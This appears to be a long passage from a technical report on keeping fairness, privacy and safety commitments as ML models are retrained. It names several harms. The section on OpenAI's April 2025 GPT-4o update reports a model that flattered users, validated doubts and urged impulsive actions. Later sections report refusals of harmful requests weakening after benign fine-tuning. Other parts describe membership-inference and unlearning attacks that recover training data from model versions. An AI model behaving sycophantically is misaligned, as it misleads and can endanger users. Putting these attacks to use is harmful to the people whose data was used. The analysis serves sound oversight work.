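The approval record should state the limits, samples and exact versions before the test is run, and the results and approver's name afterwards. Balachandran's procedure produces much of this automatically, including the tolerance, confidence level, number of labels used and result for each slice of the data.

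Test records should also include failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer testing 100 harmful candidates, each with at most a 5 percent chance of passing. At least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials, and someone who saw only the successful test would have had no reason to doubt it. Dividing the 5 percent limit among the 100 candidates reduced the share of trials in which any passed to 3 percent.

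### How reference sets wear out

A reference set becomes outdated as current patients grow less like the patients in it. The company could replace part of the set each year, but scores on the new set aren't comparable with scores on the old one. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) addresses this problem for language-model benchmarks by starting the evidence afresh for each version of the test and dividing one overall error allowance among the versions. Real differences are harder to detect just after a change.

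The company can make results easier to compare across the switch by scoring the current version on both the old and new test sets that quarter. If the current version has a gap of 4 points on the old set and 6 on the new, a candidate with a 6-point gap on the new set is no worse than the current version.

Reusing test cases does subtler damage, because the developer learns something about them from each result, and later candidates can end up fitting those cases rather than patients in general. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated an extreme scenario in which a developer submitted 50 modifications for testing on the same 100 cases and tried to exploit the results. The first model was already the best possible, so every modification was worse.

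The developer learned only whether each modification had passed. Even so, when every modification was given an ordinary test, at least one inferior model passed in 75 percent of runs. By the end, the model's ability to rank cases had fallen by 2.5 points on average, although the test results indicated a gain of at least 2 points.

Reporting only a pass or fail helps only if the threshold is also stricter. Because fifteen tests can produce many sequences of passes and failures, a simple correction has to allow for 32,767 possible tests, which makes approval very hard. Feng and colleagues proposed methods that recover some of the allowance for error after each approval. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, the best method approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under the simple correction. That method requires the developer to file an updating plan in advance,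 and candidates that stay close to the plan face a less strict threshold.

A developer who sees only "fail" can't tell which group the candidate model failed on. To address this, the hospitals could hold the reference set and show the joint board the full results by group, while the company diagnoses problems on separate data.

Even a fresh test set gives misleading results if the developer uses it both to choose a candidate and to judge it. If 20 candidates all had a true gap of 5 points and were tested on 490 returning patients from each group, the smallest measured gap would be under 1 point more often than not, assuming independent measurement errors. Candidates tested on the same patients have related errors, so the smallest measured gap would understate the true gap by less.

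Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this problem for overall performance. Across five collections of data sets, 12.5 to 25.6 percent of the updates that looked better on the data used to choose them were either no better or worse on new data. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, the share was 38 to 64 percent. Sunaryono's alternative divides the data into three parts, chooses a candidate on two and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It approves an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. With this method, the share of false improvements fell to 1.7 percent or less.

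A developer can generate new simulated test cases for every candidate model, so none have to be reused. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) takes this approach with AI systems that analyse experiments, and limits the chance of ever deploying a version with too high a false-positive rate. The method works because the simulation determines the right answer, but a hospital can't simulate patients reliably enough to test a model this way.

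### Bio-creep

If every test allows a small loss, a retrained model can pass on fresh data and still leave patients worse off than they were several releases ago. This problem is called *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where researchers may compare each new drug with the last one found to be "not much worse".

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared several policies for approving updates. They measured sensitivity, another name for the true positive rate, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. A candidate was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The policies differed mainly in the comparison they required:

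- *Reset* compares the candidate with the last approved version.
- *Baseline* compares it with the first version.
- *BAC* and *BABR* compare it with every version approved so far. They also limit mistakes over a series of releases. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a set period, while BABR allows more of them if the developer has recently produced clear improvements.

In the main simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. After two such updates, both measures are 1.25 points below where they started. But the second update still passes a comparison with the first, because it gains on one measure and loses less than 5 points on the other. If a developer released 20 such updates in a row, each measure would fall by 2.5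 points ten times and rise by 1.25 points ten times, for a net loss of 12.5 points.

The table gives average results over 50 runs of 200 periods each. The number of approved versions includes the original.

| Policy | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Reset (last approved) | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Baseline (first version) | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
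| BAC (all approved) | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| BABR (all approved) | 1.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% |

The decline continued only under Reset. The other three policies stopped it almost at once because the second candidate was worse than the original on both measures.

### Bio-creep in a fairness gap

A model can exceed a fairness limit even if every release passes its test. Suppose the limit on a gap is 5 points, and the gap starts at 2 points and grows by 1.5 with each release. If the test allows a candidate's gap to be up to 2 points wider than the last version's, the third release will pass with a gap of 6.5 points.

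| Release | Gap | Increase since last version | Increase since first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

Every release passes, although the third exceeds the limit and the sixth has more than twice the permitted gap. If the company compared each release with the first version, using the same 2-point allowance, it would stop the second release. A test against the limit itself would stop the third.

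Another simulation by Feng and colleagues showed a different weakness in comparing candidates only with the first version. Candidates improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Both measures ended at about 75 percent under Baseline, compared with about 80 percent under Reset, BAC and BABR. The first version was so poor that a candidate could lose much of the later progress and still outperform it.

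An update might narrow a fairness gap from 4 points to 1, and the next candidate might widen it to 4.5. That candidate would pass both a 5-point limit and a comparison with the first version, since it is only half a point worse, but it would undo the whole improvement. Comparing it with every approved version would prevent its release.

An approved version may have had a small gap between the two groups' true positive rates only because it performed badly for both, or because of chance in the measurement. Holding every later version to that gap could block updates that help everyone. It is better to compare each group's true positive rate with the best that an approved version has achieved for that group, and to test the gap separately against the fixed limit. The first test detects the loss of earlier gains, and the second detects a gap that grows too large because only one group benefits.

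### Delay and changing populations

Testing retrained models before release delays good updates. In a simulation where the developer retrained on a growing supply of data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95 percent. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92 percent when the developer released every candidate untested, 84 percent under Reset, and 82.5 percent under BAC and BABR. Most of the delay therefore came from testing at all, and the extra protection against bio-creep lowered average sensitivity by only another 1.5 points. When the developer never updated the model, the average was 57 percent.

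When every candidate improved both measures by 4 points, the extra protection made slightly more difference. Sensitivity averaged about 75 percent under BAC and 77 percent under Reset, though the two again ended with equal sensitivity. For the surgical company, the lower average would mean that some patients missed a call while a better version waited for approval.

BAC and BABR also rely on past data to predict which version will do better next. If the population changes in ways that keep changing which version is better, a candidate may pass just before it becomes the worse one. When Feng and colleagues simulated this, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for a model that was never updated. Averaged over the whole run, the difference was only 2.5 points. Feng and colleagues recommend using these policies only when the ranking of versions is fairly stable,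 and suggest that experts fully review the model every couple of years while an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that adapts to such changes. The policy runs several approval strategies at once, from very strict to very lenient, and gives more weight to those with the lowest recent losses. It can also withhold a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss and in the surgical case would mean leaving the decision to the nurses. If the population changes by no more than an assumed amount at each step, the average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin.

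In four simulated settings, the version with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. On ten years of intensive care records, its average loss was about 0.08. Releasing every refit untested did slightly better, at 0.075, but offers no protection if the refits get worse. The method needs reliable outcome data for every batch of cases. It also minimises the average loss over all patients, so it could approve an update that helps a large group but harms a small one, unless someone adds a separate test for each group.

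### Audits that allow for updates

An outside auditor may finish testing a model just as its owner replaces it, as happened with Upstart's credit model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines whether one audit could also cover the replacement. The auditor sees the current model's decisions on a random sample of people and knows which family of models the owner may switch to. The auditor measures the gap in selection rates between groups, which requires the model's decisions but not people's eventual outcomes.

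In a *weak* audit, the auditor looks for one model in the family with the same gap as the current one, while in a *strong* audit the auditor identifies all such models. Ajarra and Basu call this set the *prospect class*. The owner can switch to any model in it and keep the gap within a tolerance *ε* of its original value.

For a family with a finite number of models, they prove that a weak audit needs a sample on the order of:

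(18/*ε*²) × ln(8 × number of models ÷ *δ*)

where *δ* is the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 labelled decisions. The formula shows how the requirement grows and gives only a rough idea of its size. A million models would raise it to about 136,000, while a tolerance of 1 point would multiply it by 25. By contrast, estimating the selection gap of one frozen candidate to within 5 points takes only about 500 decisions from each group. Testing each candidate as it arrives is therefore much cheaper than covering a whole family in advance, unless updates are very frequent.

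Many model families are infinite, such as the set of all straight-line rules on two inputs. For these, the required sample size depends on the *SP dimension*, which measures how many distinct patterns of treatment the family can produce across the two groups. If the SP dimension is infinite, no sample is large enough. Unequal group sizes also raise the upper bound on the required sample size. When one group supplies 10 percent of the cases, the bound is 2.8 times as high as for equal groups.

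Ajarra and Basu tested the approach on the COMPAS data and on records of student performance, using a simple model that its owner might replace with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. Both errors exceed the half-point tolerance that Ajarra and Basu had set, and the larger one is nearly half of a 5-point limit.

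An update that preserves the audited gap may still break a commitment. If the old model had an 8-point gap, the new one can have an 8-point gap too. The measure also doesn't show which group does better, so an update that reversed the disadvantage would count as preserving the gap. Two models with identical selection rates can also have very different true positive rates. The surgical company would discover this difference only by testing the retrained model on patients whose outcomes it knows.

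## Keeping privacy promises and refusals through updates

A retrained model may reveal whose records were in its training data, or answer dangerous requests that the previous version refused. Comparing error rates across groups does not detect either problem.

### How repeated retraining uses up a privacy bound

Google's promise for Gboard relies on differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person. A number called *epsilon* (ε) sets the limit. Take two sets of training data that are identical except that one includes Anna's record. Training adds random noise, so either set could produce many different models. The training is differentially private if, for any group of possible models,

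probability of getting one of them with Anna's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sets swapped, whoever Anna is. At an epsilon of 0.1, her record can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the data did or didn't include Anna can become at most 52.5 percent sure that they did.

Each retraining on the same record reveals a little more. Over 52 weekly retrainings at 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total of 5.2. An observer who saw all 52 versions could then become up to 99.5 percent sure. The *advanced composition theorem* gives a lower total by accepting a small probability *δ* that the bound fails. For *k* retrainings:

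total = ε × √(2*k* × ln(1/*δ*)) + *k* × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With a *δ* of 0.00001, the two terms are 3.46 and 0.55. They total about 4.0, so the observer could still become 98 percent sure.

| Retrainings at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 104 | 10.4 | 6.0 |

Both totals are valid upper limits, so the developer can use the smaller one. With these settings, the theorem gives the smaller total only from the 29th retraining on.

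Real observers usually learn less than the theoretical limit allows. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested differentially private training against their own attacks. The training protected people well when epsilon was small but only modestly when epsilon was large. In some settings, though, the attacks came within a factor of 2 to 3.6 of the limit.

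A promise that limits epsilon in each training run therefore doesn't limit the total. A testable commitment would cap each person's total at, for example, 1 in any year. With weekly retraining, epsilon in each run would have to stay just under 0.028, which requires much more noise than an epsilon of 0.1. The noise affects small groups most, because noise that hides one person blurs a pattern based on 50 people more than a pattern based on 5,000. A developer who tightens a privacy commitment should therefore check the fairness gaps again.

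The other way to keep the total down is to use each record fewer times. If the surgical company refits its model every quarter on the latest four quarters of records, each record goes into four refits, for a total of 0.4. If it always trains on everything since release, a record from the first quarter goes into 40 refits over ten years, and its total reaches about 3.5 even if epsilon never changes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that small changes in how long a developer keeps data can shift the total and invalidate earlier assurances.

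### What two versions reveal together

Most models are trained without differential privacy, and comparing two versions of such a model can reveal much more than examining either one alone. For example, suppose a hospital reports that its first 1,000 patients stayed 4.000 days on average, and a week later that its first 1,001 stayed 4.026 days. Nobody could work out one patient's stay from either average alone, but anyone with both can calculate that the new patient stayed 30 days.

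A model tends to become more confident about records it has just trained on. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, an attacker had to tell whether a picture had been in the training data for an update. Guessing would be right half the time. The attacker was right 52 percent of the time with only one version of the model, and 79 percent with the versions from before and after the update. This advantage grew when the new data differed sharply from the old, which is often the reason for retraining.

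An attacker can sometimes learn about the new records without targeting a particular person. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) updated image classifiers with a single new picture, then compared the outputs of the old and new versions on 100 unrelated pictures. The differences alone let them identify the new picture's category, out of ten, with 96 percent accuracy on one data set and 68 percent on another. Larger updates give each record some protection. When the update contained 100 pictures, they identified its most common category 29 percent of the time, which is still nearly three times the rate for guessing.

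Privacy protection is uneven when models are updated. Hui (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, studied updates that changed one attribute of a record and found that records with rare values were easier to attack. A privacy promise can therefore fail mainly for people in small minorities, even when the average risk looks low.

Longer sequences of versions can also reveal when a record was in use. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and Deng (2026) trained an attack to infer when a record entered a model's training data and when it left. They describe someone who asks an online service many health questions while ill, stops after recovering, and later has those questions removed from the training data. An attacker who worked out the dates would know roughly when the person was ill. By default the attack requires access to every version and to the probabilities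 behind each answer, which many services don't offer. Fu and colleagues found that showing only the final answer, using differential privacy, and using a training technique called dropout each reduced the risk, but often made the model less useful.

This conflicts with other parts of a monitoring plan. Developers need old versions to separate drift from the effects of updates, and a hospital may want the right to keep one. The surgical company can keep old versions for its own tests without letting outsiders query them. If a hospital keeps an old version, the contract should forbid giving outsiders access.

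The method of updating also affects how much a model leaks about its training data. Jagielski and colleagues found that training on the whole data set leaked less than training on the new batch alone when the batch was small, but more when it was large. For language models, the choice may be between retraining all the weights and using *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that detected 82.6 percent of training records after full retraining and 1.5 percent after LoRA. That comparison used one small, old model (GPT-2) and one collection of news articles, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

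### Why a deletion promise can fail

Many developers promise to delete a person's data on request. Deleting the record from the database doesn't remove its influence on a model that has already trained on it. If the next retraining starts from that model's weights, as it commonly does for large models, the influence carries over to the new version even though the record is no longer in the training data.

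Suppose that each quarterly update moves a model's weights a tenth of the way towards the values that best fit the latest batch. A record that shaped the old weights keeps 90 percent of its influence after one update, 66 percent after a year and 12 percent after five years. In real networks, influence fades less evenly. An ordinary record may fade quickly, while an unusual one, such as a phone number, may last much longer because nothing in the new data contradicts it.

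An auditor who checked only the database would conclude that the developer had kept its promise to delete a record. The auditor should also check which weights each retraining started from, and whether any training labels came from a model that had learned the deleted record. Those labels pass on some of the record's influence even if the developer trains the next model from scratch.

The reliable remedy is to retrain without the record, starting from scratch or from a version saved before the record arrived. The surgical company could do this at every quarterly refit at little extra cost. For a large language model it can be extremely expensive, so developers have turned to *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the existing weights to reduce a record's influence.

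*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on unlearning that reconstructs deleted text by comparing a model from before the deletion with one from after it. Developers often keep both versions for auditing or rollback. If nothing else changed, the difference between them mostly reflects what the developer removed. It is therefore safer to combine a deletion with an ordinary update, and to stop outsiders using the old version once the new one is out. A developer who promises deletion "within 30 days" should allow time for this and state whether the promise covers the models as well as the database.

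### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot's developer may promise that the model won't help with dangerous requests or encourage users to harm themselves. The best-documented case of field data weakening such a promise is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained the update briefly within days in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more fully on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

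OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data.

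Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (excessive eagerness to please). Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for mental health. Its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy.

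The update generally did well in the standard evaluations OpenAI relied on, including those of behaviour, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. But no release test measured sycophancy, and the tests that could block a release on safety grounds mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help.

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well.

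Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
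| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its standing instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The model was in full release for about three days, in a product that 500 million people used each week. Neither account measures how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. Both are also OpenAI's descriptions of its own mistake, and the company presented its explanation of the cause as provisional.

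OpenAI then changed its release rules:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the user trial went well.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who have agreed to try them and give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

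The first rule matters most because a tester may notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure, while a sycophancy test will catch only a repeat of this one. The rule also lets managers override testers' impressions, as they did in April.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Training on ratings can favour agreeable answers. Refusals can also weaken after *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of examples), even when none of the examples is harmful or rewards agreement.

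*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest recent test. The team used ordinary public data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models. They sent each version 288 harmful requests and had another AI model judge whether it complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions.

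The kind of data made a large difference. Training with LoRA on three data sets of general instructions with helpful answers raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 15 to 22 points. Two other data sets, which contained maths problems and medical exam questions, mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems. Retraining all the weights did more damage than LoRA. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. After training on general instructions, this rose to 34 to 59 percent with LoRA and 54 to 84 percent with full retraining.

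Cao and colleagues also repeated each fine-tuning three times with different random seeds, and the results for the same model and data differed by up to 26 points. A developer therefore can't assume that this month's retrained model is safe just because last month's, made with the same method, passed the test.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer, however, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38 percent of the original separation, compared with 87 percent for the others.

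Developers could use a probe at the end of the request as a warning system that keeps working after an update. They could use one just before the answer to find which of several candidate models has weakened most, without reading the models' answers. Developers would need to test both uses on their own data. The probes were less accurate on requests from sources they had not been trained on, and the study didn't cover reinforcement learning, the method behind the GPT-4o update.

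#### Languages that nobody tested

A developer who tests refusals only in English can miss most of the change after retraining. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful English requests hardly changed when it was trained in English, but when it was trained in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

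After fine-tuning in Hindi, one model's compliance with English requests rose from 30 to 77 percent, while another's fell from 83 to 37 percent. The second model was the smallest, and its compliance may have fallen because it was getting worse at everything. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't reliably show which models had become less safe.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, asked how much of such a change is real. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier then flagged 17.9 percent of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2 percent before fine-tuning. They detected no change in English. The Korean rise was about the same when they left the Korean examples out of training.

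Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, but their increases were only 43 to 74 percent as large as the classifier's on the same prompts. One of the researchers also read answers and detected no significant rise. The share of the model's answers to harmless questions that the classifier flagged also rose by 5.5 points, so the classifier was probably reacting partly to a change in style. On a second model, only two of the four readers detected a rise in unsafe answers.

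Automatic classifiers are therefore useful for spotting a change but poor at measuring its size. The most common design in this research, in which one AI model judges another, may overstate the loss of refusals. The smallest of the three outside readers' estimates, 6 points, is still larger than the original flagged rate of 5.2 percent.

All three studies fine-tuned each model once, on fixed public data. They show that harmless data can weaken refusals, but none followed a product through repeated updates on its own users' conversations, so they don't show how often this happens in practice or whether the losses build up.

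### Bias after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change how a chatbot treats different groups. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined 235 fine-tuned versions of four open models. The models were fine-tuned on cleaned conversations, using methods that leave most or all of the original weights unchanged. The researchers measured bias with 15,876 multiple-choice questions. In one example, a boy and a girl stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown". A second version of the question adds that the boy finds maths too hard, so the right answer is "the boy".

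Fairness got worse overall. The largest losses came on questions whose right answer was "unknown", where a quarter of the versions lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. A wrong answer on these questions means the model picked someone without evidence, though not always the person a stereotype would suggest. But accuracy also fell on questions where the text gave the answer, and there the remaining answers leaned more heavily in one direction.

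By contrast, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A developer who checked only refusals might have approved many of the versions that had become less fair. The changes in safety also varied widely. Gemma got worse in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama stayed fairly stable. Refusals of requests for child abuse content and adult content, among the most reliable before fine-tuning, fell the most on average.

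The small average loss of safety seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' results. The training data may explain much of the difference, since they found that the kind of data mattered a lot. The methods differed too. Taraghi and colleagues found that LoRA and a similar technique often preserved or slightly improved safety. The losses came mainly from methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and learn extra input to place before each prompt.

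### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the new training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which training data with about 5 percent refusals was often enough for models to respond safely to about 95 percent of harmful prompts.

*DataRx* (2026) reports that a small number of good safety examples made a fine-tuned model much harder to misuse, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain, perhaps because the model learned to refuse only the kinds of request the examples covered. With a lower-quality set, safety got worse as the examples' share of the training data increased.

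Nikkumbh and colleagues compared mixing with *SafeGrad*, which adjusts each training step to avoid undoing the model's refusals. Both used 47 refusals that the original model had written. The table averages two runs of each method. Its last column shows how often the model refused safe English questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

| Version | Korean answers flagged as unsafe | Safe English questions refused |
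|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no remedy | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% |

Mixing five copies of the 47 refusals into the training data removed most of the rise in flagged answers, but the model then refused about 50% more safe questions than the original did. The comparison may overstate the benefit of mixing, because the refusals answered prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, and nobody read the repaired models' answers to check whether the classifier passed them only because they were worded like refusals.

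A commitment about refusals therefore needs two limits in every language the product serves, one on harmful requests answered and one on safe requests refused. Suppose a developer allowed flagged Korean answers to rise by at most 2 points above the original model's level, and refusals of safe English questions by at most 3. Mixing in five copies would exceed only the second limit, SafeGrad would exceed only the first, and mixing in a single copy would exceed both. The developer would have to keep the original model until it found a better combination.

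## Reversing drift once it is found

Repairing a chatbot's refusals can make it turn away safe questions, and repairs to a fairness gap have side effects too. The wrong repair can even widen the gap. The developer and the field operators should therefore work in this order:

1. Confirm that the gap is real and that people are worse off because of it.
2. Limit the harm with a temporary measure that is easy to undo.
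3. Find the cause.
4. Choose a remedy that acts on that cause.
5. Test the repaired model as strictly as any other candidate.
6. Repair past decisions where that is still possible.

Limiting harm comes before finding the cause because the search can take months, especially when outcomes arrive late.

### From the alert to the cause

Once staff have ruled out data faults and chance, they still have to check how the model's use is affecting patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can get worse at ranking patients because its use is helping them, and can keep ranking them well while its use does harm. For example, if doctors stop offering an operation to patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do badly without it, which makes the model look accurate.

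The hospitals in the surgical case can compare each group's readmission rate with that group's rate before they used the model. If group A's rate has fallen from 20 to 12 percent, a lower true positive rate in that group probably means the nurses' calls are working.

If the harm is real, the temporary measure doesn't have to close the gap between groups. After a year of updates, the surgical model catches 86 percent of patients who return in group A and 78 percent in group B. Calling everyone who scores above 17 percent instead of 20 might raise these rates to 90 and 84, which would leave a gap of 6 points, but fewer patients in either group would go without a call. The company should also stop refitting the model until it knows the cause.

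| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap jumps at one update, but not in the release version scored on the same cases | A lost correction or faulty training data | Roll back, then restore the correction |
| The release version and the current one have the same wide gap | Changes in the cases | Recalibrate by group, or retrain on recent data |
| Overall accuracy improves while one group's errors rise | Training that favours the larger group | Reweight, or add a constraint to training |
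| Far fewer outcomes are known for one group | Selective labels | Collect outcomes from randomly chosen cases |
| New versions agree with each other but not with fresh human labels | Training on the model's own labels | Roll back and collect human labels |
| Recorded risk falls only among people who received help | Interventions that work | Stop training on those records and consider a hold-out group |

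### Rollback

Returning to an earlier version of the model is usually the fastest remedy. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. This works best when a single recent update caused the drift. It can't undo a leak of personal data, because anyone who copied the model's answers still has them. Going back can also restore the influence of records that people have since asked the developer to delete.

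Rolling back to an old version of a model fails if the world has changed since that version was trained. Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, report that the median predicted survival age for people with cystic fibrosis in the UK rose by more than ten years within a decade. A survival model from the start of that decade would now be far too pessimistic.

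A rollback can also restore a promise while making every group worse off. On the latest patients, the surgical company's release version has a 5-point gap, just within the limit. Suppose it catches 80 percent of returning patients in group A and 75 percent in group B. It would then miss six more of every 100 returning patients in group A than the current version does, and three more of every 100 in group B. The company would do better to repair the current version.

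### Recalibration by group

If a group's outcome rate has changed but the model still ranks its members correctly, adjusting that group's scores may be enough. Asiaee and Aryan give a formula for this:

new score = *w*₁ × old score ÷ (*w*₀ + (*w*₁ − *w*₀) × old score)

Here *w*₁ is the group's new outcome rate divided by its old one, and *w*₀ is the same ratio for the share of people without the outcome. If group A's readmission rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, *w*₁ is 1.5 and *w*₀ is 0.875, so a score of 20 percent becomes 30 percent.

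The company can estimate the new rate from the latest scores without waiting for outcomes. This again assumes that patients with a given outcome still resemble earlier patients with that outcome.

Even an adjustment that corrects the scores can break a fairness commitment. If the cut-off stays at 20 percent, every patient in group A who used to score at least 12.7 percent now gets a call. Group A's true positive rate goes up while group B's stays the same, so the gap between them widens.

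*Multicalibration* is a more general method that uses recorded outcomes. It divides people by group and by score, then adjusts the scores until the average prediction in each cell is close to the observed rate. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested it on 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department in Boston. They measured the average error of the predicted risks within groups defined by both ethnicity and gender:

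| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 8.3 points |
| Corrected for ethnicity and gender separately | 7.4 points |
| Corrected for each combination of the two | 6.5 points |

The model's overall ability to rank patients hardly changed. The procedure aimed for an error of at most 1 point in every cell, but 6.5 points remained on test patients, which shows how hard small groups are to correct. The researchers split their records into training and test halves at random, so the study can't show how long such a repair lasts as patients change.

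Recalibration that ignores groups is less dependable. In the study of veterans by Davis and colleagues, it fixed the accuracy gap between men and women in only one of three models.

### Separate cut-offs

A developer can also keep the scores unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group. Lowering group B's cut-off from 20 to 18 percent might raise its true positive rate from 78 to 82 percent and narrow the gap to 4 points, but with more unnecessary calls. The surgical company's commitment record requires the same cut-off for both groups, so the hospitals' board would have to approve the change.

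*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) is the broadest recent test of this remedy. Narla tested 21 combinations of model and data set, using a standard tool that chooses cut-offs to equalise selection rates.

| Gap in selection rates before correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
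| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Under 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Two checks on the measurements reverse all five failures among the large gaps. The first excludes groups with fewer than 30 test records and reverses four of the failures. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, for example, one model's gap appeared to grow from 55 to 71 points, but the test set included only one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants. With the small groups excluded, the gap shrank from 39 to 19 points.

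The second check is to choose the cut-offs on records the model has not trained on. A random forest predicting students' results had fitted its training records perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those records worked badly for new students, and the gap grew from 24 to 36 points. With cut-offs chosen on held-out records, the gap fell to less than 1 point.

Three of the four small gaps widened after correction, but the evidence against correcting small gaps is weaker than that count suggests. The three gaps went from 0.5 to 1.6 points, from 0.9 to 3.1 and from 1.8 to 1.9. Two of them were between types of business applying for farm loans, not between groups of people. A developer with a small gap should still measure the effect of a correction before releasing it, because correcting a small gap has little to gain.

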